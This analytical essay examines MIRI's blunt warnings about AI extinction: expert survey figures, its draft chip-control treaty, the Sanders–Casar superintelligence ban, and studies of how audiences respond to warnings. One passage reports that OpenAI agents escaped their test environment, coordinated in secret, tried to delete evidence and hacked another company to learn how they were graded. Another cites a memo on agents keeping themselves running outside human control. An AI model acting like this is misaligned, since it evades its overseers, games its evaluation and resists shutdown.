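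In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed expected attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that humans would go extinct or permanently lose control of their future before 2100. The answers ranged from 5 to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14 and 50%. Only nine of the 59 said 70% or more.

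| Who gave the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response in the near term | Over 90% |
| Median summit respondent, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Alexander, 2025 | p(doom), no time span given | Below 25% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Existential risk from AI | 1 to 10% |
| Buck, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | About 35% |

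A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1 in favour and a 25% chance is 3 to 1 against, so the odds differ by a factor of 27. But the two figures measure slightly different things. The summit's question covered every cause and included futures in which people survive without power, both of which raise the estimate. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. MIRI's figure assumes that governments don't act, which widens the gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% without government action, and sees a 50% chance that governments will act and remove nearly all the danger, would also answer 25%.

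There was much less disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The median respondent gave it an even chance by 2033, and the 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers had pointed to about 2032, though the definitions may differ. MIRI and its allies mostly disagree about what happens after that. Buck, for example, gave an AI takeover a 35% chance within ten years. He mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction over the following three centuries. Together these figures imply an extinction risk of about 9%, which Buck takes seriously but which doesn't support the book's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it.

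These allies do want more advocacy. The organisers asked respondents to choose up to three fields that most needed a large increase in resources. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy, while technical safety research ranked tenth out of fourteen, chosen by 15%. On this point, much of the field has moved in the direction MIRI took in 2024.

But respondents don't necessarily want MIRI's kind of advocacy. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they gave +0.78 to work on people using AI to seize power and −0.14 to work on AI itself taking over. Almost all of the reluctance came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more. The list of risks had no separate entry for a pause or moratorium. One respondent wanted one and would have given it "much more", arguing that the difficulty of winning a halt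 must be weighed against how fragile every other plan looks.

The survey covers only part of the field. One critic guessed that the summit's guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety, and said that widely read essays had promoted the concern about human power grabs to them beforehand. An organiser thought the essays had less influence than the critic suggested. Another commenter listed MIRI and the campaigners for a pause among the groups that didn't share the summit's dominant outlook. People who aren't worried about AI at all were also unlikely to attend. The range of expert opinion is therefore wider at both ends than the survey suggests, and the 25% figure doesn't measure what AI researchers in general believe.

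### What the extra confidence costs

Most of the people in this survey would agree that AI could kill everyone and that companies are taking a reckless gamble, but not that AI will kill everyone. A legislator who hears MIRI's warning and then asks another specialist will probably hear a much lower estimate of the risk. Even if that specialist is also alarmed, the legislator will have learned that MIRI's claim goes further than its own allies would go, and may discount the rest of what MIRI says. Moderate groups then have to spend time explaining how they differ from MIRI, as MacAskill tried to do with his donor.

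A stronger claim also requires stronger evidence. The Reason reviewer's demand would have been harder to make of a book that claimed a one in four chance of disaster. Barnett and colleagues could likewise accept that AI poses specific risks in certain contexts and argue only against inevitable extinction. Because Yudkowsky and Soares claimed near-certainty, critics could rebut the book without showing that the danger is small enough to ignore.

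The drawback of the book's strong claims depends on the audience. Alexander, Mowshowitz and the reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum all recommended the book, although it claims more than they believe, because they wanted other people to take the subject seriously. They knew enough to discount its claims themselves. A newcomer can't do this, and may believe the whole claim or none of it. The reviews can't show which happens more often, because nearly all of them come from people who write about such subjects for a living or had already made up their minds about AI.

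MIRI could not honestly remove this drawback by presenting its allies' figures as its own. But its leaders could follow Bensinger's suggestion and give more space to the points MacAskill and Buck accept. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is 25% would still have a strong reason to ask why any company is allowed to take that risk. Yudkowsky and Soares made it harder to emphasize these shared points by putting the most disputed claim on the cover.

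## Blunt warnings to lawmakers and governments, 2025 to 2026

MIRI wants public support because only governments can impose a halt. In 2025 it began showing governments a draft treaty, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence. By then AI systems had broken out of their test environments, and people inside AI companies were asking for a slowdown, so it is hard to tell how much MIRI influenced the proposal.

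### The draft treaty

MIRI put a draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out. Its Technical Governance Team then expanded this into an international agreement, which MIRI presents as an example of how countries could halt the development of superintelligence until they can build it safely.

The plan works by controlling chips. Soares told Exame that training a frontier AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to treat these chips like the fissile material used in nuclear weapons, so that governments know where the chips are and international monitors can watch them. On Clearer Thinking, Bourgon discussed chip tracking, inspections, training limits and an agreement between the two countries.

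Chips are convenient to control because a large training run needs so many of them. The computing in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a hundred thousand of them running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, more than the threshold in SB 1047. Ten chips would take about 2,700 years to do the same. Inspectors can therefore miss a few chips without much harm, as long as they find the large collections.

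Better algorithms weaken this protection. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after a little over eight years ten chips could do the same job in 100 days. The treaty's ban on research into more efficient algorithms is meant to prevent this. The ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can do such research with little equipment, while a data centre with a hundred thousand chips is difficult to hide.

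Soares thinks a deal between the United States and China would be enough to stop any company or other country from pursuing superintelligence alone. For that to work, the two powers would have to notice a third country collecting chips and be willing to stop it, even if it had not signed any agreement. Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes in TIME raised the same problem. MIRI's governance team has published follow-up posts arguing that countries could enforce the agreement and citing historical precedents for defensive coalitions. But states form such coalitions when they agree that something threatens them, and they do not yet agree that AI does.

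They would also need China. A memo listed in MIRI's updates argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to take part in global AI governance since at least 2017, and collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures. Soares also mentioned a remark by President Xi Jinping about not losing control of the technology. Such statements are encouraging but easy for a government to make. An offer to let foreign inspectors count Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence of willingness. Soares doesn't think there are decades left for negotiation, though he points out that countries often reach agreements quickly in a crisis.

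The governance team also compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass people. It concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe, according to MIRI's June 2026 newsletter. This conclusion helps explain why MIRI insists on a halt, but it will persuade only readers who accept MIRI's estimate of the danger under the other three responses.

### Meetings, testimony and one bill

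Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have done most of MIRI's work with officials, mainly in Washington. In 2024 and 2025 the team took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, where it tried to make the rules more relevant to the danger of misaligned AI. Late in 2025 Bourgon testified to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. Around the same time Aaron Scher, one of the governance researchers, spoke about verification on an expert panel for the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Neither Canada nor the board could bring about a halt without the United States and China.

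Outsiders can check that Bourgon testified, but not what MIRI says about its private conversations. In December 2025 MIRI reported that its meetings with policymakers were more productive than a year before and that people in government found its papers useful. It didn't name these people or the members of Congress it said the book had influenced. Politicians are often polite to visitors, and in mid-2025 most elected officials MIRI asked to endorse the book had declined to comment publicly. MIRI also said it remained to be seen how much of the interest would turn into action.

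Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up the book at a congressional hearing, recommended it and said that the title told people everything. This is the clearest public sign that the book had reached Congress.

The book gave Sherman, who had already warned about superintelligence in a 2007 speech, something to show his colleagues. His bill, the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, would do much less than MIRI wants. According to his office, it would fund research and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to find ways of detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition and self-replication in AI systems. Incrementalists have long wanted research of this kind. MIRI's argument does not involve self-awareness.

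### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further on 3 September 2026, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office described the bill as forthcoming. They released it on 23 September, still without a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

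The bill resembles MIRI's request in its aim but differs in how it would work, as the summary by Sanders and Casar makes clear.

| | MIRI's halt | The Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide, with the United States and China at the centre | The United States, which would also seek agreements abroad |
| What it restricts | Large collections of chips, large training runs and research into more efficient algorithms | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
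| How long it lasts | Until people know how to build superintelligence safely | Permanently for superintelligence, temporarily for other advanced AI |
| Enforcement | Inspections and arms control, with airstrikes as a last resort | Up to 20 years in prison, and the forced closure of companies |

The permanent ban is stricter than MIRI's proposal, since MIRI hopes people will build superintelligence one day. The pause on other advanced AI is much weaker, because it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies could then release advanced systems with the department's approval. MIRI would consider that dangerous if the department approved systems nobody knew how to align.

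The bill also bans systems based on their abilities, so an inspector would need to know what a system can do, perhaps before it is finished. Roll Call reports that Casar tried to address this by including "precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. A limit on chips is easier to check but will also stop some harmless projects.

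The bill's sponsors have described the AI it would ban in two different ways. Their one-page summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only matched people at many tasks would be illegal under the first wording but might be legal under the second. MIRI usually means AI more capable than either definition requires.

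The bill had not become law by December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans. Common Dreams reported that Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass the ban after the November elections, and he and Casar were still pushing for it on 1 December. Even a Congress that supported the ban would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

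Other legislators have supported parts of the same programme. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said Congress's top priority must be to rein in AI companies, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special House session on AI in September. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, with support from several parties. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

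Some campaigners who share the fear of superintelligence wanted a more cautious response. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would produce voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

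### Whom the politicians cite

Sanders quotes scientists and people who work at AI companies, and the press release for the ban doesn't mention MIRI or its book. In November he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which is much lower than MIRI's. Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists from the leading companies would have to warn Congress. Several employees of those companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Scholz was nearly as blunt as MIRI's book, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

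In an earlier opinion article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders justified a moratorium on new data centres by citing the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky had refused to sign that letter because he thought it asked for too little. Three years later, it was still useful to Sanders, who was about to ask for much more. The small request did not prevent a larger one in this case, though one case can't show that small requests generally lead to large ones.

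Politicians don't always name the people who influenced them. A senator may prefer to quote a Nobel laureate such as Hinton even if he first heard the argument from Soares. Sanders also said of his bill that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, an image very close to Soares's bus. The resemblance is little evidence that he borrowed it, because people often compare bad policies to driving off a cliff.

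### What else happened in 2026

Several other events could explain the calls for a ban, and their dates help to narrow down which ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | A House committee discusses AI escaping human control, and Sanders describes the same fear |
| September 2025 | MIRI's book comes out |
| March and April 2026 | Sanders proposes a moratorium on data centres and holds a forum on AI as an existential threat |
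| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei publishes an essay calling on the industry to control its pace |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar release their bill |

The most likely reason for the timing of Sanders's bill is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents extremely hard tasks and tried to keep them off the internet. Sanders opens his 3 September essay, *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), with messages the agents sent one another. He then explains that more than 1,000 of them got online, coordinated in secret, tried to delete the evidence and hacked another company to find out how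 OpenAI was grading them. His office said that this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta made the bill necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" also came before the ban. According to Fortune (2026), the employees asked for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter's supporters included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming increase in AI's intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky had asked outsiders in TIME to stop a race that researchers could not stop alone, and by 2026 many researchers were asking for the same kind of help under their own names.

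Coxon's resignation drew in politicians who had said much less, though it can't have caused Sanders and Casar's announcement of the ban, which came five days earlier. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reported Coxon's charge that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Luna's request for a special session followed within a day, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, answered Coxon directly.

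Coxon was as blunt about the danger as MIRI but asked for far less. According to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*, he told NBC that Congress should let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked out a long-term way to slow them. Politicians responded to his warning even though he didn't demand a worldwide halt, so a blunt warning can evidently accompany a modest request, although Soares argues that the two look odd together. Coxon also had an advantage over MIRI that didn't depend on wording, since he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

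Coxon gave MIRI some support on another point by saying that executives and senior researchers often choose their words in the press to sound sensible but tell him in private that they are afraid. In 2024, Duleba had made a similar claim about policy organisations without offering evidence. Coxon is only one former employee, but two colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

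Amodei's essay came later still, after Sanders and Casar had announced what their bill would do but before they released the text. It may have made slowing down more respectable by the time the text came out.

None of these events explains why Sanders began to worry. He said in July 2025 that very knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI and might end up controlled by it. The previous month, at a House committee hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, the committee's senior Democrat played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned about a rogue AI army. Both warnings came before MIRI's book was published, but that doesn't completely rule out MIRI's influence, because Soares had been meeting congressional staff since 2023 and MIRI was already showing the book to officials by mid-2025.

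### Could MIRI have caused it anyway?

Other organisations were closer to the people who proposed these bans. Sanders's forum in April 2026 featured the physicist Max Tegmark, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese academics, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The institute also organised the Washington conference on 15 September where Sanders and Casar promoted their ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jeffrey Ladish, another AI safety campaigner, had appeared with Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI.

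Andrea Miotti of ControlAI writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group, which drafted Sobel's bill, had spent months sharing a draft ban with congressional offices from both parties. Like MIRI, ControlAI openly warns of extinction. If its draft shaped the American bill, that would be evidence that blunt campaigning works, but not that MIRI itself was important.

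The sponsors' summary of the bill includes neither a limit of a few chips for people without a licence nor a ban on research into efficient algorithms, both unusual features of MIRI's draft treaty. If the bill had adopted either, MIRI would be a likely source. The summary does include a ban on AI that can escape human control, but several groups had requested one.

MIRI could provide better evidence by publishing the dates of its briefings, with the offices' permission, so that others could see who changed their position afterward. It would also need to compare those offices with similar ones it had not briefed. If, say, 20% of the briefed offices later supported a ban and 15% of the others did, the briefings would account for only about a quarter of the support in the offices MIRI visited. Even this comparison would be misleading if MIRI mostly met people who were already sympathetic, as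 Sherman was. If MIRI had more meeting requests than it could handle, it could choose at random whom to see first and compare them with those still waiting.

Researchers could also ask congressional staff where they first came across the idea that AI might kill everyone, without mentioning MIRI. People's memories are unreliable, but if many staff named the book before July 2026 and few did afterward, the Hugging Face incident would better explain the later interest.

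MIRI may have had a larger effect indirectly. The About MIRI page claims a central role in building the field of AI alignment, and the idea that a capable AI might pursue the wrong goals spread from that field into the companies. If people such as Hubinger and Coxon are worried partly because of that work, MIRI helped shape the views of witnesses whom Congress now listens to. But it did so mainly through its research and earlier writing for specialists, so that success would be weak evidence that the blunt public campaign it began in 2023 was effective.

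MIRI opens its autumn newsletter, *Meeting the moment*, by announcing that the global conversation on AI has started. It says this followed Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown by chief executives and over a thousand employees, and the series of incidents with rogue AI. That is a reasonable account. MIRI had an argument, a book and a draft treaty ready when the conversation began, and Bourgon had said in 2024 that early policy work might be useful after an AI disaster had alarmed politicians. Being prepared is useful even to a group that didn't create the opportunity, though it is hard to measure how useful.

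### Governments still refuse a halt

By December 2026 no government had agreed to the halt MIRI wants, and President Trump had openly opposed one. Speaking at the United Nations on 22 September, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that he also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" sounded fake. He apparently did not know that "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. If officials follow the order, they will call ordinary software by the name MIRI uses for the technology it wants to ban.

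Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was far ahead of China. MIRI directly challenges this belief by claiming that nobody would survive to enjoy such a victory. So far it has not persuaded Trump, whose agreement a treaty needs most. Vice-President J.D. Vance sounded more cautious. Miotti quotes him as telling AI companies to stop if they are building Frankenstein, though the condition leaves Vance free to say that they aren't.

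The administration has preferred voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an executive order from June 2026 that lets companies choose whether to share their most advanced models with the government before releasing them. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not stop the companies from building superintelligence.

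In late November or early December, Amodei proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI. Experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) warned that the law would still allow dangerous progress. MIRI can fairly say that the range of policies people discuss in public has widened a great deal since 2023, when reporters laughed at a question about extinction, but not yet that a halt has become likely.

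### How MIRI now judges partial measures

In autumn 2026 MIRI also published a position piece by Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Scher begins by pointing out that MIRI has warned of extinction for over two decades, while people in policy have learned of the danger only recently. Many of them have now received proposals milder than MIRI's, and MIRI has to decide how to respond to these.

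MIRI has not scaled back its request. The About MIRI page says "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, MIRI went further and told its supporters that this was an excellent time to ask their representatives for an international halt.

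MIRI is also sceptical of safety work that lets the AI race continue. Soares compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install fume extractors in their laboratory, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work. In a recent memo, MIRI disputes the popular idea that someone could simply pull the plug on a rogue AI, arguing that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. This is consistent with MIRI's own request for an off-switch, which would let governments stop a project before it produces such an agent, whereas the memo is about switching one off after it has escaped.

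MIRI does work on smaller steps when they could lead to a halt. Its governance team wants to prepare detailed proposals for politicians who are ready to monitor chips but not to ban anything, and to work out which laws would require chips with tamper-proof records of their use. These steps would let governments verify a treaty later. The team's work on the European code is harder to explain this way, because the code regulates companies that keep developing AI. In that work, MIRI acted much like the incrementalists and tried to improve a modest measure that was going ahead anyway. It can do so candidly as long as it tells officials that it considers the measure inadequate.

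The About MIRI page calls extinction both "a live possibility" and the default outcome in the same passage. Buck, MacAskill and most of the experts in the 2026 summit survey could accept the first description but not the second. A politician might likewise support monitoring chips because extinction is a live possibility, without believing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

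## What surveys and experiments show about blunt warnings

Much of the evidence so far on the effects of MIRI's bluntness comes from people with a stake in the matter, who report endorsements, private meetings or a lost donor. Researchers have also measured how audiences respond to warnings about AI, but the study closest to MIRI's case did not compare a blunt warning with a mild one.

### The survey at Soares's Harvard talk

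On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections, including that AI trained on human writing may be easier to align. The audience asked the last questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of listeners' views before and after the event. MIRI cited the survey when it told supporters that the talk had "made waves".

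For the main question, listeners estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

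About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who completed both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
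| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares emphasise that the median rose from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two ranges, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. When the middle person is near the edge of a range, a few changed answers can move the median by a whole range. The average, which rose by about six points, describes the audience better.

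Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits Duleba's view that the public is more receptive than people in the field, but newcomers may also have been swayed because they did not know the best counterarguments. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, and the talk may have changed how much people thought they had known.

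Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But confidence would also rise if a good speaker had persuaded them of something false.

The audience was far from typical. Kestin and Soares point out that AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the global priority statement, compared with 59% of Americans in an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

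An unusual audience and missing replies can inflate a measured shift in opinion. Suppose, as an invented example, that hearing a talk would raise half the public's estimates by 10 points and leave the other half's unchanged. The average rise across the whole public would be 5 points. People who are open to the message are more likely to come, so an audience of 100 might contain 80 of them and 20 of the others. The average rise in the room is then 8 points. If 60 of the 80 fill in both surveys but only five of the 20 do, the average rise among those who reply is 600 ÷ 65, or 9.2 points. That is nearly twice the true figure for the public, even though everyone answered honestly.

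At Harvard, 91 of the roughly 180 listeners are missing from the matched results. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise in the room was about 3 points instead of 6. An unusual audience can also hide an effect, since a listener whose estimate starts at 90% has little room to raise it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the missing replies, and add that listeners may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after such a talk.

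The wording of the question may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey of researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. At Harvard, the wording could have raised the estimates both before and after the talk, so it casts more doubt on how high the estimates were than on how much they changed.

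The survey is fair evidence that listening to Soares for an hour made some interested people more worried, at least while they were still in the hall. Everyone heard the same talk, so nobody can tell whether a milder one would have affected them more or less.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, which also warns openly of extinction, has taken its message to legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its adviser García Martínez (2026) describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 of them she met the politicians themselves, who were members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026, more than 100 politicians had signed the group's statement.

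*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the total had reached 125 by 5 May, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The post's two writers disclose a conflict of interest, as they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Politicians did sign it, which is a good reason to distrust confident advice about what they will tolerate. But ControlAI used only one version of the statement, so the signatures do not show whether a version without the word would have won more support or less.

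ControlAI contacted as many politicians as it could, so it has no randomly chosen control group. Those who agreed to meet an unfamiliar organisation were probably more open to its message than those who did not. Later signers also had other reasons to sign. García Martínez writes that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues. By July 2026 Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords and former Labour MP, was leading the campaign (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*). García Martínez also credits sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress with getting politicians' attention.

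lgonza tries to make up for the missing control group by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or some 45 a year. ControlAI recruited at a rate of about 94 a year, on a subject few politicians had thought about. That is impressive, but the campaigns asked for different commitments in different years, and none of them was a cautious campaign about AI.

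The statement is also milder than MIRI's message. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, but gives no probability. It asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the British government had already promised. García Martínez says the group pushed more directly for a ban as politicians came to understand the issue. Her experience supports naming extinction early, but it also supports starting with a modest request, which MIRI has avoided.

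ControlAI's campaign is now big enough for a randomized test of its warnings. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). For each new invitation, its staff could randomly choose whether the first email mentions extinction, then compare how many politicians in each group agree to meet.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

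Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

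The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

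The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. People considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones, and the immediate harms remained their main concern even after they had read about extinction.

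This is good evidence against one objection to MIRI, that warning of extinction makes people indifferent to bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines is very different from hearing Soares say that everyone will die and that governments must stop AI development. The experiment also compared extinction headlines with other headlines or none, so it does not show how a blunt account of extinction compares with a cautious one.

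People's greater concern about immediate harms could support either tactic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 preprint on how to mobilise the public, recommends that campaigners talk about AI risk in concrete rather than catastrophic terms. Yet it also lists films that roused the public, including *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war. That film made a catastrophe concrete by showing what it would do to ordinary people, as Yudkowsky and Soares tried to do with the story of Sable.

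### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

Leicht doubted that AI safety groups could count on the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes its moderate allies look more reasonable. The effect can also be negative, if people blame the moderates for being allied with the extreme group.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers independently varied what the first group demanded and how it behaved.

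In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to end fossil fuel use within a year or, in the moderate version, to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The other experiment, about animal rights, had the same design.

In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 when the other group used violence and vandalism. More extreme demands made almost no difference. Support for the moderates averaged about 71 whether the other group wanted to end fossil fuels in one year or in 15.

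In the animal rights experiment, extreme demands cut support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53, and extreme tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. Demanding an end to all human use of animals therefore reduced support more than throwing blood and entrails over delivery trucks did.

MIRI makes an extreme demand, the halt, but uses moderate tactics such as publishing, giving interviews and meeting officials. The airstrikes in its proposal are part of the demand, because governments would carry them out under the policy. If these experiments apply to AI, MIRI's bluntness would do little to help or harm moderate groups and would mostly reduce support for MIRI itself.

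That would partly ease MacAskill's fear of damage to other people's work. But his rich acquaintance thought "AI safety" simply meant stopping AI, whereas the participants in these experiments read about two groups with different names and aims. Simpson and colleagues warn that their method favoured a positive effect, because participants read about both groups within minutes and could easily compare them. The moderates may fare worse over a longer period, or when opponents deliberately treat the groups as one. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, and donors and legislators may react differently.

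Other experiments on tactics have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, participants read invented newspaper articles about movements that were peaceful, violent or a combination of the two. In one experiment, a violent wing increased support for the moderates. In the other, it reduced support for the radicals, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly. Both experiments concerned violence, which MIRI does not use.

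Demands and tactics are harder to tell apart when the tactic is speech. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. In its three experiments, such tactics reduced support for a cause because people identified less with the movement. A listener may find "everyone dies" inflammatory even if MIRI says it politely. Simpson and colleagues did not test a group that made an extreme factual claim, so their results don't show how people respond to MIRI's near-certainty about extinction.

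### What Americans tell pollsters

Comparable long-term data on attitudes to AI are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs*, but the polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults it asked were very or somewhat concerned. By December 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. YouGov later reported that it had risen since March 2025.

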